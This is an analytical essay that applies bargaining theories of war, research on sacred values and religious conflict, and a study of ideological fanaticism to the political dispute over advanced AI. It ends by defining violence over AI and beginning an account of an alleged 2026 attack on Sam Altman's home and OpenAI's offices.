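Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars. He suggests two possible examples, abortion in domestic politics and the choice of a king, and finds neither "wholly convincing". Governments usually have several disputes at once, so one side can accept a loss in one dispute in return for a gain in another. They can also pay each other. The United States bought Louisiana from France, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Rivals can take turns, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts without fighting. When leaders reject such arrangements, Fearon thinks the reason usually lies in politics at home. European princes once traded territory freely, but nationalism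 later made such trades dangerous for leaders.

A lottery works even if nobody can divide the province. A and B could draw lots that gave A a 60% chance of winning it. A would then expect 60 and B would expect 40, each 10 more than from a war.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) generalises this argument. Fighting over an indivisible prize is a lottery that also harms both sides, so they would always do better to draw lots with the same odds. Indivisibility therefore cannot be a separate cause of war. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing and can still fight for an expected 30, so it will keep its word only if somebody can make it do so. Powell compares the problem to arbitration between two companies, which saves them the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

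Powell's proof assumes that people care only about who gets the prize and what they lose by fighting. Some believers would find it offensive to draw lots for a holy city. If each side found the draw itself as bad as losing more than 10 units, both would rather fight, and his conclusion would not hold for them. Finding out how often people feel this way requires psychological research rather than a model.

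### When one side will soon be stronger

Powell argues that most commitment problems arise from a large and rapid change in power. Suppose the province yields 100 units a year and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of this income. One country has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but its rival is growing stronger, and next year that chance will be only 20%.

| | Declining country fights now | Declining country waits |
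|---|---|---|
| First year | 48 | Up to 100 |
| Each later year | 48 | At most 36 |

If the declining country fights now, it can expect 48 a year, which is 60% of the remaining 80 units. If it waits, its rival could later win 64 a year by force (80% of 80), so the rival will demand at least that much and leave no more than 36. Even if the rival gives up the whole 100 in the first year to avoid an attack, by the end of the sixth year the declining country will have received less in total than if it had fought. The rival could promise to leave it 50 a year for ever, and both would prefer this to war, but once the rival is strong it has no reason to keep the promise.

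A small shift in power does not have this effect. If the declining country's chance fell only from 60% to 50%, it could still obtain up to 60 per year afterwards, so it would have no reason to attack.

Powell finds that the same logic applies when striking first gives a large advantage, and when the prize is itself a source of military power, as the Golan Heights were in the 1967 war. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The theory is therefore better at explaining why a war starts than why it ends.

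### Sacred places

The political scientist Ron Hassner takes indivisibility more seriously than Fearon and Powell do. In a 2003 article on sacred places, he argues that a place is indivisible when believers think dividing it would destroy its value, when its boundaries are clear to them, and when nothing else could replace it. Offering believers money or half of the site therefore does not resolve the dispute.

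The dispute over Ayodhya in northern India fits his account well. In 1992 a Hindu crowd demolished a sixteenth-century mosque that they believed stood on the birthplace of the god Rama, and about 2,000 people died in the riots that followed. In 2010 a court divided the land into three parts, two for Hindu groups and one for Muslims. All three groups appealed. In 2019 India's Supreme Court gave the whole site to the Hindus and gave the Muslims a larger plot elsewhere.

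But governments have divided holy places by force. Jews and Muslims both revere the building in Hebron that they believe contains the tomb of Abraham. After an Israeli settler killed 29 Muslims at prayer there in 1994, Israel gave each religion its own part of the building and exclusive use of the whole building for ten days a year. Neither side considers this arrangement just, and it depends on soldiers at the doors. This supports Powell's argument, because a government can divide the building as long as it can enforce the division.

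Indivisibility can also develop during a dispute. Powell cites Hassner's later finding that the longer a dispute over land lasts, the more people see the land as indivisible. He also cites Stacie Goddard's argument that indivisibility depends on how leaders justify their claims. A leader who has called a city the eternal possession of his people finds it harder to give part of it away than one who has talked about roads and water.

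### Offers that make people angrier

A sacred value is one that its holders refuse to trade for money or other material gain. Many psychologists had suspected that people overstate this refusal and will compromise if offered enough. Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested this idea in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007) with people directly involved in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

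| Group | Number of people | Share treating the issue as sacred |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli settlers (giving up land) | 601 | 46% |
| Palestinian students (Jerusalem and the right of return) | 719 | 54% |
| Palestinian refugees (the right of return) | 535 | More than 80% |

Everyone in these experiments opposed compromise, but the researchers counted an issue as sacred only for those who said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify giving way. They then gave each person one of three hypothetical peace deals at random. In one experiment, the basic deal asked Palestinian students to accept two states and give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second version added that Israel would pay every Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. In the third, Israel would instead formally give up what it believed was its sacred right to the West Bank.

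As economists would expect, the payment made the deal more acceptable to opponents who did not hold the issue sacred. Among those who did, the payment increased anger and support for violent opposition. The same happened when the added benefit was a life free from war and terrorism.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. Among students who held the issue sacred, they roughly halved the odds of reporting intense anger and disgust (an odds ratio of 0.518). In a hypothetical case where 30% would have reacted this way without the concession, about 18% would do so with it. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell by three quarters. Among refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack fell by about half.

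The respondents were judging hypothetical deals. They were also not randomly assigned to hold the issue sacred, so those who did may have differed from the others in further ways, such as how much they distrusted any Israeli or American offer. But the deals were randomly assigned within each group, so it is hard to explain the results by the respondents' character alone.

The concessions also did not make people more confident that the deal would succeed. They seem to have worked by showing respect or sharing the loss, so they would not solve a commitment problem. A Hamas spokesman told the researchers in 2006 that an Israeli apology for the events of 1948 would allow talks on the right of return to begin.

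Sacred values need not be religious. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran as finding the same backfire over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, he and the political scientist Robert Axelrod argue that negotiators can sometimes make progress by changing how people describe such a value without changing the value.

### Religious civil wars in statistics

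If religion makes disputes indivisible, religious wars should be harder to settle by negotiation. *Fighting with Faith* (Svensson 2007) examined the civil conflicts that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded between 1989 and 2003, pairing each government with each rebel group that fought it. A pair was significantly less likely to reach a negotiated settlement when either side made explicitly religious demands, such as a state under religious law. The chances of settling were no different when the two sides merely belonged to different religions.

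In Northern Ireland, most people on one side were Catholic and most on the other Protestant, but they fought over whether the territory should belong to Ireland or the United Kingdom. In 1998 they agreed to share power.

E-International Relations contrasts Svensson's result with an earlier one by Russell Leng and Patrick Regan, who compared more than 700 mediation attempts between 1945 and 1995 and found that religious differences did hinder mediators. The two results may be compatible, because Leng and Regan were not studying civil wars.

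Svensson's finding does not prove that the religious demands caused the deadlock. Rebels who have decided never to settle may choose religious language to keep their supporters loyal. Groups with religious demands have also compromised in negotiations. In 1997 an opposition alliance led by an Islamic party ended Tajikistan's civil war in return for 30% of government posts. In 2015, when the government no longer needed the deal, it banned the party. This was the kind of commitment problem Powell describes. *What We Know*, a review of the research by Political Violence at a Glance, concludes that nobody yet knows whether religious claims are negotiable.

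In *Getting Religion?* (2007), Monica Duffy Toft counted 42 of the 133 civil wars between 1940 and 2000 as religious, and 34 of these involved Muslims on at least one side. She explained this partly by "outbidding", in which leaders who feel threatened compete to appear more devout than their rivals to win supporters, money and weapons. She also pointed to oil, the closeness of Islam's holiest sites to Israel, the duty of jihad, and the absence from Islamic history of an internal war like Europe's Thirty Years' War. Citing Toft's work, Sedaca's *Syria* reports that religious civil wars last 105 months on average, against 81 for others, and that 26% of them start again, against 12%.

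Deciding which wars are religious is difficult. Toft published a new list in *Getting Religion Right in Civil Wars* (2021), and Bormann, Cederman and Vogt checked it against her notes in *Getting Religion Wrong* (2024). Her notes described religion's role as ambiguous or disputed in 19 of the 41 wars in which she considered it central. The list includes the Iraqi war that began in 2003, although the first insurgents included former officials, nationalists and tribal fighters as well as Islamists.

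Bormann and colleagues also compared religion with language, which most studies of religious war do not do. They tested whether groups that differed from the country's dominant group in religion were more likely to fight the government than groups that differed in language. In two of their four tests, the groups that differed in language were more likely to fight, and the other two tests showed no significant difference. They say that researchers who study religion alone cannot tell whether it is special, but they do not claim that religion is harmless. Ragnhild Nordås's *Are Religious Conflicts Bloodier?* similarly found that religion was of limited use for predicting the number of battle deaths.

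These studies suggest that negotiations succeed less often when a side makes religious demands, but they give no good reason to think that living beside people of another faith makes war unusually likely.

### The French Wars of Religion, 1562–1598

Around 1560, perhaps one in ten people in France was Protestant, and the share among nobles was much higher. The crown was weak. King Henry II had died in 1559 after a jousting accident, and from the end of 1560 his widow, Catherine de' Medici, governed for their ten-year-old son, Charles IX. In January 1562 she allowed Protestants to worship outside town walls. On 1 March the Duke of Guise, a leading Catholic nobleman, came upon a Protestant congregation in a barn in the town of Vassy, and his men killed about 50 people. The Protestant Prince of Condé seized Orléans a month later, and the first war began.

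Townspeople did much of the killing. In her 1973 article *The Rites of Violence*, the historian Natalie Zemon Davis compared riots with the price of grain and found that hunger did not explain them well. The rioters were often craftsmen, merchants and clergy, not mainly the very poor. Many riots began during worship, for instance when a procession passed people who refused to kneel, or when church bells drowned out a Protestant sermon, as in Paris in December 1561.

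Davis argued that the crowds thought they were ridding their town of a pollution that might bring God's anger on everyone. Catholic crowds burned Protestants' bodies or threw them into rivers, as if to purify the place. Protestant crowds more often smashed statues and altars, and when they attacked people, they tended to target priests. Many rioters believed they were doing what the authorities ought to have done. The worst massacre began in August 1572, when the king's council decided to kill the Protestant leaders who had come to Paris for a royal wedding. Catholic militiamen and residents then killed perhaps 3,000 people in the city, and crowds in other towns killed several thousand more.

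In some places, people could live with religious difference. The historian Olivier Christin has described towns whose Catholic and Protestant residents swore to protect one another, whatever happened elsewhere. Davis studied riots, so her evidence shows what violent crowds had in common, not how often neighbours of different faiths kept the peace.

The crown made repeated settlements during the wars. Four of them show how they tended to fail.

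| Settlement | What Protestants received | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Amboise, 1563 | Worship on many nobles' estates and in one town per district | In 1567 Protestant leaders, alarmed by a Spanish army near the border, tried to seize the king |
| Longjumeau, 1568 | The same terms, if they disbanded their army | Within six months the crown withdrew toleration and their leaders fled to avoid arrest |
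| Saint-Germain, 1570 | Wider worship, and four fortified towns for two years | The massacre of 1572 |
| Beaulieu, 1576 | Worship almost everywhere outside Paris, and eight fortified towns | Catholics formed armed leagues, and war resumed within a year |

Each agreement divided worship by place and by rank, so negotiators found ways to split a question that many people thought indivisible. Enforcing the split was harder. The king was supposed to apply the terms impartially, but he was also a Catholic with an army. Protestants who disarmed, as at Longjumeau, had only his word to rely on, and those who kept their fortresses looked like rebels. This is close to Powell's commitment problem, but Powell models each side as a single actor, whereas the kings of France could not make their own subjects obey. Catholic crowds attacked Protestants whose worship was legal, and the high courts delayed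 registering edicts they disliked.

In 1584 the king's last brother died, and Henry of Navarre, the Protestants' leader, became heir to the throne. The dispute was now over the crown, which was harder to divide than control of towns. A Catholic League led by the Guise family, with Spanish money, fought to exclude him. When he besieged Paris in 1590, thousands of its people starved before a Spanish army relieved the city. In 1593 Navarre, by then Henry IV, became a Catholic, and Paris opened its gates the next year. He also paid League nobles to submit, which his minister Sully estimated cost about 32 million livres. His conversion removed the religious objection, and the money then won over the leaders. This order resembles what Ginges and colleagues found, although a single case cannot show that the order mattered.

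### What the Edict of Nantes did

The Edict of Nantes, which Henry issued in April 1598, treated the two religions unequally. Catholic worship was to return everywhere. Protestants received freedom of conscience throughout the kingdom and could worship publicly in places where they had recently done so, in two places in each district, and on certain nobles' estates, but not in Paris. They could hold public office and attend schools and hospitals. Special courts with both Protestant and Catholic judges heard their cases. Separate royal warrants let them keep about 150 towns and castles as places of refuge for eight years, and the crown paid for garrisons in many of them.

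The garrisons eased the commitment problem for a time, because Protestants could resist if the king broke his word. Louis XIII went to war with the Protestants in the 1620s and captured their main stronghold, La Rochelle, in 1628. The next year he took away their fortresses but let them keep their right to worship. Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685, 87 years after it was issued and 56 years after the Protestants lost their fortresses, and perhaps 200,000 of them fled the country.

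Exhaustion also helped the edict. The wars had killed perhaps two to four million people, mainly through hunger and disease, and by 1598 the League's nobles had made peace with the king and Spain was negotiating to do the same. The edict's terms resembled those of Beaulieu in some respects, but the king who offered them was an experienced soldier whom Protestants had followed and Catholics now accepted.

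### Whether religion masked a struggle for power

Some historians have treated the French wars mainly as a contest between noble families who used religion to raise troops. Enrico Davila, an Italian who had fought in them, emphasised the nobles' ambitions in his history of 1630. Alliances between Catholics and Protestants are good evidence for this view. In the 1570s Catholic nobles who resented the king's advisers fought on the Protestant side, led for a time by the king's brother. In 1589 the Catholic king Henry III joined forces with the Protestant Henry of Navarre against the Catholic League.

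The view that religion was an excuse for noble ambition explains the crowds less well. No nobleman stood to gain when neighbours killed a Protestant weaver, and many Parisians endured starvation when they could have surrendered to Henry IV, who had promised to protect their religion. If religion had been only an excuse, the League could have found another one when Henry converted in 1593, but its support collapsed. Mack Holt, who wrote a widely used history of the wars, puts religion back at the centre, though he treats it more as membership of a community of believers than as a set of doctrines.

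Both accounts can be true of different people. Toft argues in *Religion, Civil War, and International Order* that religion becomes central to a war when threatened leaders can improve their chances of survival by invoking it. This works only if enough followers already care about religion. Wikipedia's *Religious war* cites the historian Konrad Repgen's warning that those who start a war may have several aims, including some that historians can no longer discover. The same article repeats an encyclopedia's count that religion was the main cause of 121 out of 1,763 wars. That figure depends on how the editors separated religion from politics, a distinction people in the sixteenth century seldom made.

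### Which demands about AI can be split

Most policies in the AI dispute are easier to divide than the French throne.

| Demand | How the sides could split it |
|---|---|
| Speed of development | A cap on the computing power for each new model, or a minimum time between models |
| Licensing | The size of model that needs a licence, the tests it must pass, and exemptions for research |
| Outside inspection | The number of inspectors, the systems they can see, and what they may publish |
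| Never build superintelligence | Only by time or by conditions, such as a pause until scientists agree that it is safe |

The two sides cannot take turns on whether to ban superintelligence, since a government can lift a ban later but may not be able to undo the creation of a superintelligence. Drawing lots would not help either, because a person who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has no reason to accept a 60% chance that it gets built in order to spare the country a political quarrel.

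Supporters of building superintelligence also expect losses from delay, since people may die of diseases that AI could have cured. These losses grow with each year of delay, so a short pause is easier for them to accept than a long one. They can therefore compromise more easily than somebody who believes that any superintelligence would be fatal. Campaigners such as PauseAI, who would lift a ban once developers had shown that the technology was safe, leave room to bargain over what counts as proof, but Stop AI rules this out by seeking a permanent ban.

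High stakes also make bargains more fragile, even when the sides can divide the prize. Suppose the province in the first example were worth 10,000 units and each country's losses from war stayed at 10. A's share would have to be between 5,990 and 6,010. If each country overestimated its chance of winning by one percentage point, A would expect 6,090 from fighting and B 4,090, and no split of 10,000 could satisfy both. When the province was worth 100, the same error would still leave room for a deal. If the losses from fighting seem small compared with the prize, people who think the future of humanity is at stake may therefore fail to agree even though they are calm and willing to compromise. The losses from a war between nuclear powers, however, would be large.

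No published experiment has tested whether anyone treats a position on AI as sacred. Researchers could copy the design of Ginges and colleagues. They could ask opponents of superintelligence whether any benefit to their people would change their minds, then offer some of them money and others a concession in principle. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder sounds like a sacred value. But Koçak and colleagues found that experts mostly disagree about forecasts and causes, and people who oppose AI because of a forecast should change position if the forecast changes, while those who believe that creating a mind greater than a human one is wrong in itself would not. If many people hold that belief, a promise to share AI profits with every citizen might anger them, as the payments angered people in the experiments, while satisfying those who mainly fear for their jobs.

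### Whether a decisive lead creates a commitment problem

Within a country, a law can bind both sides because courts and police enforce it. A company that accepts a licensing rule does not need to trust the campaigners who demanded it. This protection is incomplete because, as Powell notes, one Congress cannot bind the next. Supporters of a pause may fear that a later Congress will repeal it, and companies may fear that a temporary rule will become permanent. But both can expect another election, and neither risks losing everything by giving way once.

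No higher authority can force governments to keep their promises to each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to states competing over advanced AI and argues that commitment problems in particular add to the risk of a pre-emptive war. If one country will soon have a superintelligence that makes it far stronger than all its rivals, it can promise to share the benefits, but its rivals could not make it keep that promise.

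In Powell's model, a coming shift in the odds of winning can make an early attack worthwhile only if war would destroy less than half of what the sides are fighting over. A nuclear war could easily destroy more than half, so the usual version of the argument gives little reason to expect one. However, this calculation assumes that the stronger country would still suffer heavily if it used force later, and so would have to leave something for its rival. A superintelligence might let its owner win with almost no losses. The rival could then expect to be left with nothing after the shift, and even a terrible war now might look better than waiting. The danger therefore depends on how decisive a lead people believe AI will bring, and experts disagree widely about that.

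The rival would also need to believe that an attack would work. An attack might destroy data centres but not the knowledge of how to build others, and the rival could not be sure how close the leader was.

A slower pace helps in this model because it gives the stronger country time to make concessions. In the earlier example, the declining country's chance of winning fell from 60% to 20% in a single year, and fighting would have left it better off from the sixth year onwards. If the same fall took four years, its rival could concede the whole prize in each of those years, and fighting would take more than 20 years to come out ahead. A government that cares mainly about the next decade would then have no reason to attack. This argument for slowing down does not depend on fear of AI itself. But the leading country has little reason to trust its rivals to slow down too unless it can see what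 they are doing.

Inspection could therefore matter more for peace than the exact speed limit, because it would let each government find out that another had broken an agreement before power had shifted much. The Protestants' garrisons had a similar purpose. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a harsher equivalent for AI, arguing that states would deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any such project. Like a garrison, this threat protects a promise only while the side relying on it can still carry it out.

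## Ideological fanaticism and whether AI beliefs show it

Bargaining models of war assume that leaders want to avoid losses and will take account of evidence about their chances of winning, but some leaders have done neither. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and colleagues argue that a mindset they call ideological fanaticism helped cause most deaths from mass violence since 1800. They mainly fear that a fanatical ruler will one day control superintelligent AI, since a system that faithfully obeyed someone like Stalin would be a disaster for almost everyone. People in the AI dispute also accuse one another of being zealots, and the essay's definition of fanaticism offers a way to check that charge.

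### The three marks

Fanaticism, as Althaus and colleagues define it, has three marks:

1. *Certainty.* Fanatics believe that a scripture, a party or a leader cannot be wrong, and they treat doubt as wicked as well as mistaken. A Khmer Rouge slogan declared that the party's organisation could not make mistakes.
2. *Division into good and evil.* Fanatics see a sacred "us" and an irredeemable "them", who deserve extreme punishment. Former allies can end up among the enemy. Stalin executed Trotskyists, and Islamic State murdered Muslims whom it considered insufficiently pious.
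3. *Readiness to use any means.* Fanatics expect victory to bring a perfect society or paradise, so they accept whatever achieves it, including mass killing. Some come to admire cruelty for its own sake.

Each mark comes in degrees, and a person can have one without the others. Althaus and colleagues imagine a "Bayesian Nazi", a man who holds Nazi beliefs but adjusts them to the evidence and so might change his mind. Someone who is certain and full of hatred but refuses to use violence does far less harm than he could. They think people who show all three marks strongly are the most dangerous. Some followers of a movement are true believers, while others join out of fear or ambition.

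Althaus and colleagues estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6–12% of humanity, are fanatics. The estimate rests mainly on surveys, many of them more than ten years old, that asked whether violence for a religion or cause can be justified, so it measures support for violence rather than violent acts. Fanatics are most dangerous when they control a government. Althaus and colleagues consider only three authoritarian states, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, to be clearly under fanatical rule. Together these account for about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output.

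### How the list of atrocities was made

Althaus and colleagues claim that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800. They counted 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, and 266 million in total. The ten deadliest account for 181 million of these deaths, or 68%. For each of the ten, they judged whether totalitarian communism, fascist ethno-nationalism or religious fundamentalism was among the handful of most important causes.

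The ten include the Second World War (split into three entries), Stalin's Soviet Union, Mao's China, and two nineteenth-century Chinese civil wars, the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt. The two exceptions are the Congo under King Leopold II of Belgium, where they consider greed the main motive, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to rivalry between the great powers.

In a wider calculation covering every event with more than 500,000 deaths, fanatics caused 174 million of the 253 million deaths (69%) and other actors caused 40 million (16%). The remaining deaths, about 39 million, fit neither label. Totalitarian governments caused 138 million of the deaths attributed to fanatics, but Althaus and colleagues argue that the fanaticism usually came before the totalitarian rule. Hitler published *Mein Kampf* years before he took power, and Lenin was calling for a "war of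 extermination" in 1906.

The figure of eight out of ten depends on several choices about what to count:

| Change to the method | Effect on the list |
|---|---|
| Count the Second World War once | Two new events enter, and the fanatical share falls to between six and eight of ten |
| Adjust deaths for world population | The Napoleonic Wars probably enter, and the share falls to seven of ten |
| Include famines that nobody intended | British India (25–30 million deaths) and Mao's Great Leap Forward (about 30 million) enter |
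| Start before 1800 | The Atlantic and the Arab slave trades enter, with more than 15 million deaths each |

The first two changes leave the conclusion largely the same. The last two matter more, because the slave trades ran mainly on profit, and few people would call the British administrators of India fanatics. Althaus and colleagues leave out unintended famines because they want to know what people do on purpose. They apply this rule unevenly, since they also count deaths from hunger and disease for the two Chinese civil wars and the Congo, where records are poor. They estimate that direct violence caused only about half of the deaths in the Chinese wars.

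### The Taiping Rebellion

Hong Xiuquan, a village teacher in southern China, repeatedly failed the examinations for government office. During an illness in 1837 he had visions. After later reading a Christian pamphlet, he came to believe he was the younger brother of Jesus, with orders to rid the world of demons. He gathered followers among the poor of Guangxi province, and in 1851 they proclaimed the Heavenly Kingdom of Great Peace. They captured Nanjing in 1853 and ruled from there until 1864.

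The Taiping showed all three marks of fanaticism. One of Hong's chief lieutenants claimed to speak with the voice of God, so arguing with him meant defying God. The Taiping called the ruling Manchus demons, and after taking Nanjing they killed most of the Manchus in the city, including women and children. *Religious Nationalism, Violence, and Taiping Christianity* describes their ideology as combining an exclusive religious identity with militant nationalism.

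But China was already unstable. In a University of Chicago study, Zhang lists a series of regional uprisings before the Taiping one, and other major rebellions between 1850 and 1873. Several had no doctrine comparable to that of the Taiping. The Nian rebels in the north, for example, grew out of bandit gangs in a region ruined by floods. Some large revolt would probably have broken out even if Hong had passed his examinations.

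The dynasty's armies also did much of the killing. When they retook Nanjing in July 1864, many Taiping took poison and the soldiers executed many others. United Coalition of Reason's *The Taiping Rebellion* (2017) puts the deaths in that battle at 100,000 in three days, a figure that probably comes from the victorious general, who had reason to exaggerate. The total for the whole war is just as uncertain. Althaus and colleagues give more than 20 million, while Naked Capitalism's *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (2018) cites an estimate of 70 million.

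Hong's doctrine helps explain why a local revolt held together for more than a decade, why its leaders would not settle with the dynasty, and why they killed Manchus for being Manchu. It explains less about the starvation or the conduct of the imperial troops. Calling the doctrine "a major driver" is therefore fair, but adding every death in the war to a total for fanaticism overstates its role.

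### Objections and replies

Readers raised several objections when the essay appeared online. One compared ideology to a small man riding an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. He argued that the Mongols built an empire without thinking their enemies evil, that the Chinese rebels had real grievances, and that Germany's resentment after the First World War might have led to violence under another ideology. He blamed large imbalances of power instead, but made an exception for Stalin's Great Purge because it served no purpose even for the regime.

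Althaus and colleagues accept that grievances, instability and the pursuit of power contributed to the Holocaust, the Great Purge and the Cultural Revolution, but argue that these events would plausibly not have happened without fanatical ideology. They also doubt that imbalances of power are the main cause, since the United States was far stronger than any rival between about 1990 and 2015, yet few large wars between states took place.

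The elephant comparison works better for wars of conquest than for campaigns of extermination. A ruler who wants land has an ordinary motive for fighting the people who hold it, but no such motive explains why Germany murdered Jews across occupied Europe while its war economy was short of workers.

Ideology and self-interest can also work together. In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) puts the death toll of mass killings since 1900 at 80 to 200 million. He argues that ideology often leads to killing by making ordinary ideas about security more extreme. Leaders convince themselves that a group of civilians is a mortal threat and that only killing them will remove it. On this account, perpetrators need not be utopian or feel any special hatred.

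The Cultural Revolution shows how hard it is to assign motives for mass killing. *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* estimates that 1.1 to 1.6 million people died, based on the published histories of 2,213 counties and cities. The authorities killed most of them while rebuilding their control, and rebel groups killed far fewer. Mao's beliefs may have started these events, but many of the officials who carried out the repression may have wanted order, promotion or their own safety.

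Another objection, from an Indonesian doctoral student in sociology, concerned the role of liberal democracies in the anti-communist massacres of 1965–66. Between 500,000 and 1 million Indonesians were killed, and Western governments encouraged the killing and supplied intelligence. Althaus and colleagues agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but they attributed the killing to fanatical anti-communism and regarded Western support for it as a betrayal of liberal principles. A different reader replied that Marxists excuse communist crimes in the same way, by saying the leaders betrayed the cause.

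Their answer was that the two systems differ in design. American officials had to hide such operations from Congress and the public, and the government later released documents that let people condemn the operations, whereas Leninism deliberately removes the courts, newspapers and rival parties that could expose and condemn them. This is a good argument for liberal institutions, but it does not show that people who believe in liberalism are immune to fanaticism. The coding also remains a problem, because if a movement counts as fanatical for taking part in a massacre, the link between fanaticism and massacres is true by definition.

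A similar complaint was that selecting only intentional killings guarantees that fanaticism will appear among the causes. Althaus and colleagues reply that people also kill deliberately for profit or strategic advantage, as two of their ten cases show. That answers the charge of circularity, but their classifications are still open to hindsight bias. They write that they are not historians and remain unsure about many of them. Anyone who knows how a movement ended will find its early speeches more sinister. Fanaticism is also easier to document, because fanatics leave manifestos and people who kill for money seldom explain themselves. In a better test, historians would rate movements from their early writings alone, without knowing which ones later killed, and the sample would include many that never did.

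### Strong conviction, high estimates and single causes

Martin Luther King Jr. held views that most white Americans of his time considered extreme. Althaus and colleagues cite him as an example of strong moral conviction without fanaticism, because he remained open to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and rejected violence. He was sure that segregation was wrong, but he wanted segregationists to change their minds and live alongside the people they had oppressed.

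A high estimate of risk is also different from fanatical certainty. Someone who gives a 95% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone has made a forecast. Whether they are a fanatic depends on whether any evidence could lower the number and on how they treat people who say 5%. Someone who puts the risk at zero and regards doubters as traitors is closer to fanaticism, despite a reassuring view of the future.

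Philosophers also use "fanaticism" to mean a willingness to stake everything on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Suppose a person can either save 900,000 lives for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion. The gamble saves a million lives on average, so someone who goes strictly by the average takes it, even though it almost certainly saves nobody. This reasoning doesn't depend on an enemy or a dogma, but it could still lead to the third mark, because almost any act looks worthwhile if the possible benefit is large enough. One reader warned that longtermism could inspire fanatics in this way, and Althaus and colleagues agreed that the principles of effective altruism might carry a similar risk.

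Devoting one's life to a single cause is not fanatical either. People who campaign only against drunk driving may know little about other subjects, but they seek a change in the law and accept that other citizens will vote on it. A PauseAI volunteer who thinks only about AI can do the same.

### The marks in writings about AI

The table applies the three marks to two opponents and two promoters of advanced AI. PauseAI and Amodei are fairly clearly not fanatical. Yudkowsky and Andreessen are harder to judge.

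| Writer | Certainty | View of opponents | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, campaign material | Has cited a survey average of about 14% for extinction; would lift a ban on proof of safety | People to persuade | Lobbying and lawful protest; its rules forbid violence |
| Yudkowsky, *Time* (2023) | Says everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence under anything like present conditions | Researchers trapped in a race | A treaty that governments enforce, by airstrike if necessary |
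| Amodei, essays of 2026 | Expects great benefits and warns of catastrophe; would stop if nobody could build AI safely | Calls some critics "doomers" but shares many of their fears | Outside evaluators, agreements between companies, law |
| Andreessen, manifesto (2023) | Claims that more technology can solve any material problem | Lists "enemies", but says they are ideas | Free markets |

Amodei's proposal to admit outside evaluators counts strongly against the charge of fanaticism, since it would give others the means to prove him wrong. His tone was less open in November, when he rejected a pause, but he still named a condition for stopping.

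Yudkowsky's wording comes close to the first mark. He wrote in *Time* that human extinction was the obvious result, not a remote possibility. However, he bases this on an argument that others can inspect, not on an infallible authority, and he has changed his mind on the central question. MIRI's first aim was to build superintelligence, but he later concluded that this would be far too dangerous. Rather than calling researchers in the industry evil, he wrote that many share his fears and carry on because they believe others would continue without them.

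His position on means is the most doubtful part. Besides the airstrikes, he wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. A reader could take this as "any means necessary". But he wants states to act under a treaty whose terms everyone knows in advance, and he has repeatedly rejected violence by individuals. Governments already threaten force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and few people call this fanatical. Accepting a risk of nuclear war is much more extreme, and is defensible only if his forecast is close to correct.

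Andreessen is a borderline case in the other two respects. Much of his manifesto consists of short statements that begin "We believe", with no probabilities and no mention of what result would change his mind. His claim that slowing AI is a form of murder makes its opponents responsible for deaths, which is hard to reconcile with his assurance that his enemies are only ideas. He also adapts a line by Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, an Italian poet who later supported Fascism, to describe technology as a "violent assault on the forces of the unknown". The violence is a metaphor, however, and Andreessen asks for free markets and less regulation. Like most manifestos, this one may also overstate its writer's certainty.

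There is other evidence against fanaticism. Koçak and colleagues found that experts mostly dispute forecasts and causes. People who disagree about AI have also written articles and signed letters together, which fanatics would probably have regarded as treason.

Leader Maynard's account suggests that a text would be more dangerous if it argued that the threat comes from particular people rather than a technology, that those people have forfeited protection, and that no law or treaty could stop them in time. A promoter of AI could make the same argument against campaigners or regulators. None of the four writers in the table makes it, though Yudkowsky and Andreessen both describe stakes that a reader could use to justify it. Public writings also reveal little about small circles that write mainly for themselves, such as the Zizians, a group from the fringe of the rationalist movement whose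 members prosecutors have linked to several killings.

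## Which attacks count as violence over AI

Journalists and researchers have linked AI to shootings, arson, power cuts and hundreds of broken cameras. Some of the attackers hardly mentioned AI, and others who feared it attacked people who had nothing to do with it. The number of attacks "over AI" therefore depends on a definition, and a workable one has three tests:

1. *Violence.* Somebody used physical force against people or property. Threats and unfinished plans belong on a separate list.
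2. *Target.* The attacker chose the target because of its part in developing, funding, hosting, regulating or using AI. A useful check is whether the attacker would probably have left it alone if it had no connection with AI.
3. *Motive.* The attacker acted on a belief about AI or the buildings it runs in, such as a fear of extinction, unemployment or surveillance.

The tests apply to every side of the dispute. An accelerationist's assault on a campaigner for a pause would pass them, although no such attack is publicly known. A crime in which the criminal used AI to imitate somebody's voice would fail, because AI would be only a tool. An attack can pass whether or not the attacker meant to kill, belonged to a movement or was of sound mind. Courts decide some of those questions, and a trial may also show that the police arrested the wrong person, so any classification made before a verdict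 is provisional.

### The attack on Altman's home and OpenAI's offices

Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman. They say he set fire to the outside gate of Altman's house at about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April 2026. Less than an hour later he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, damaged the glass doors and told security guards that he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was injured.

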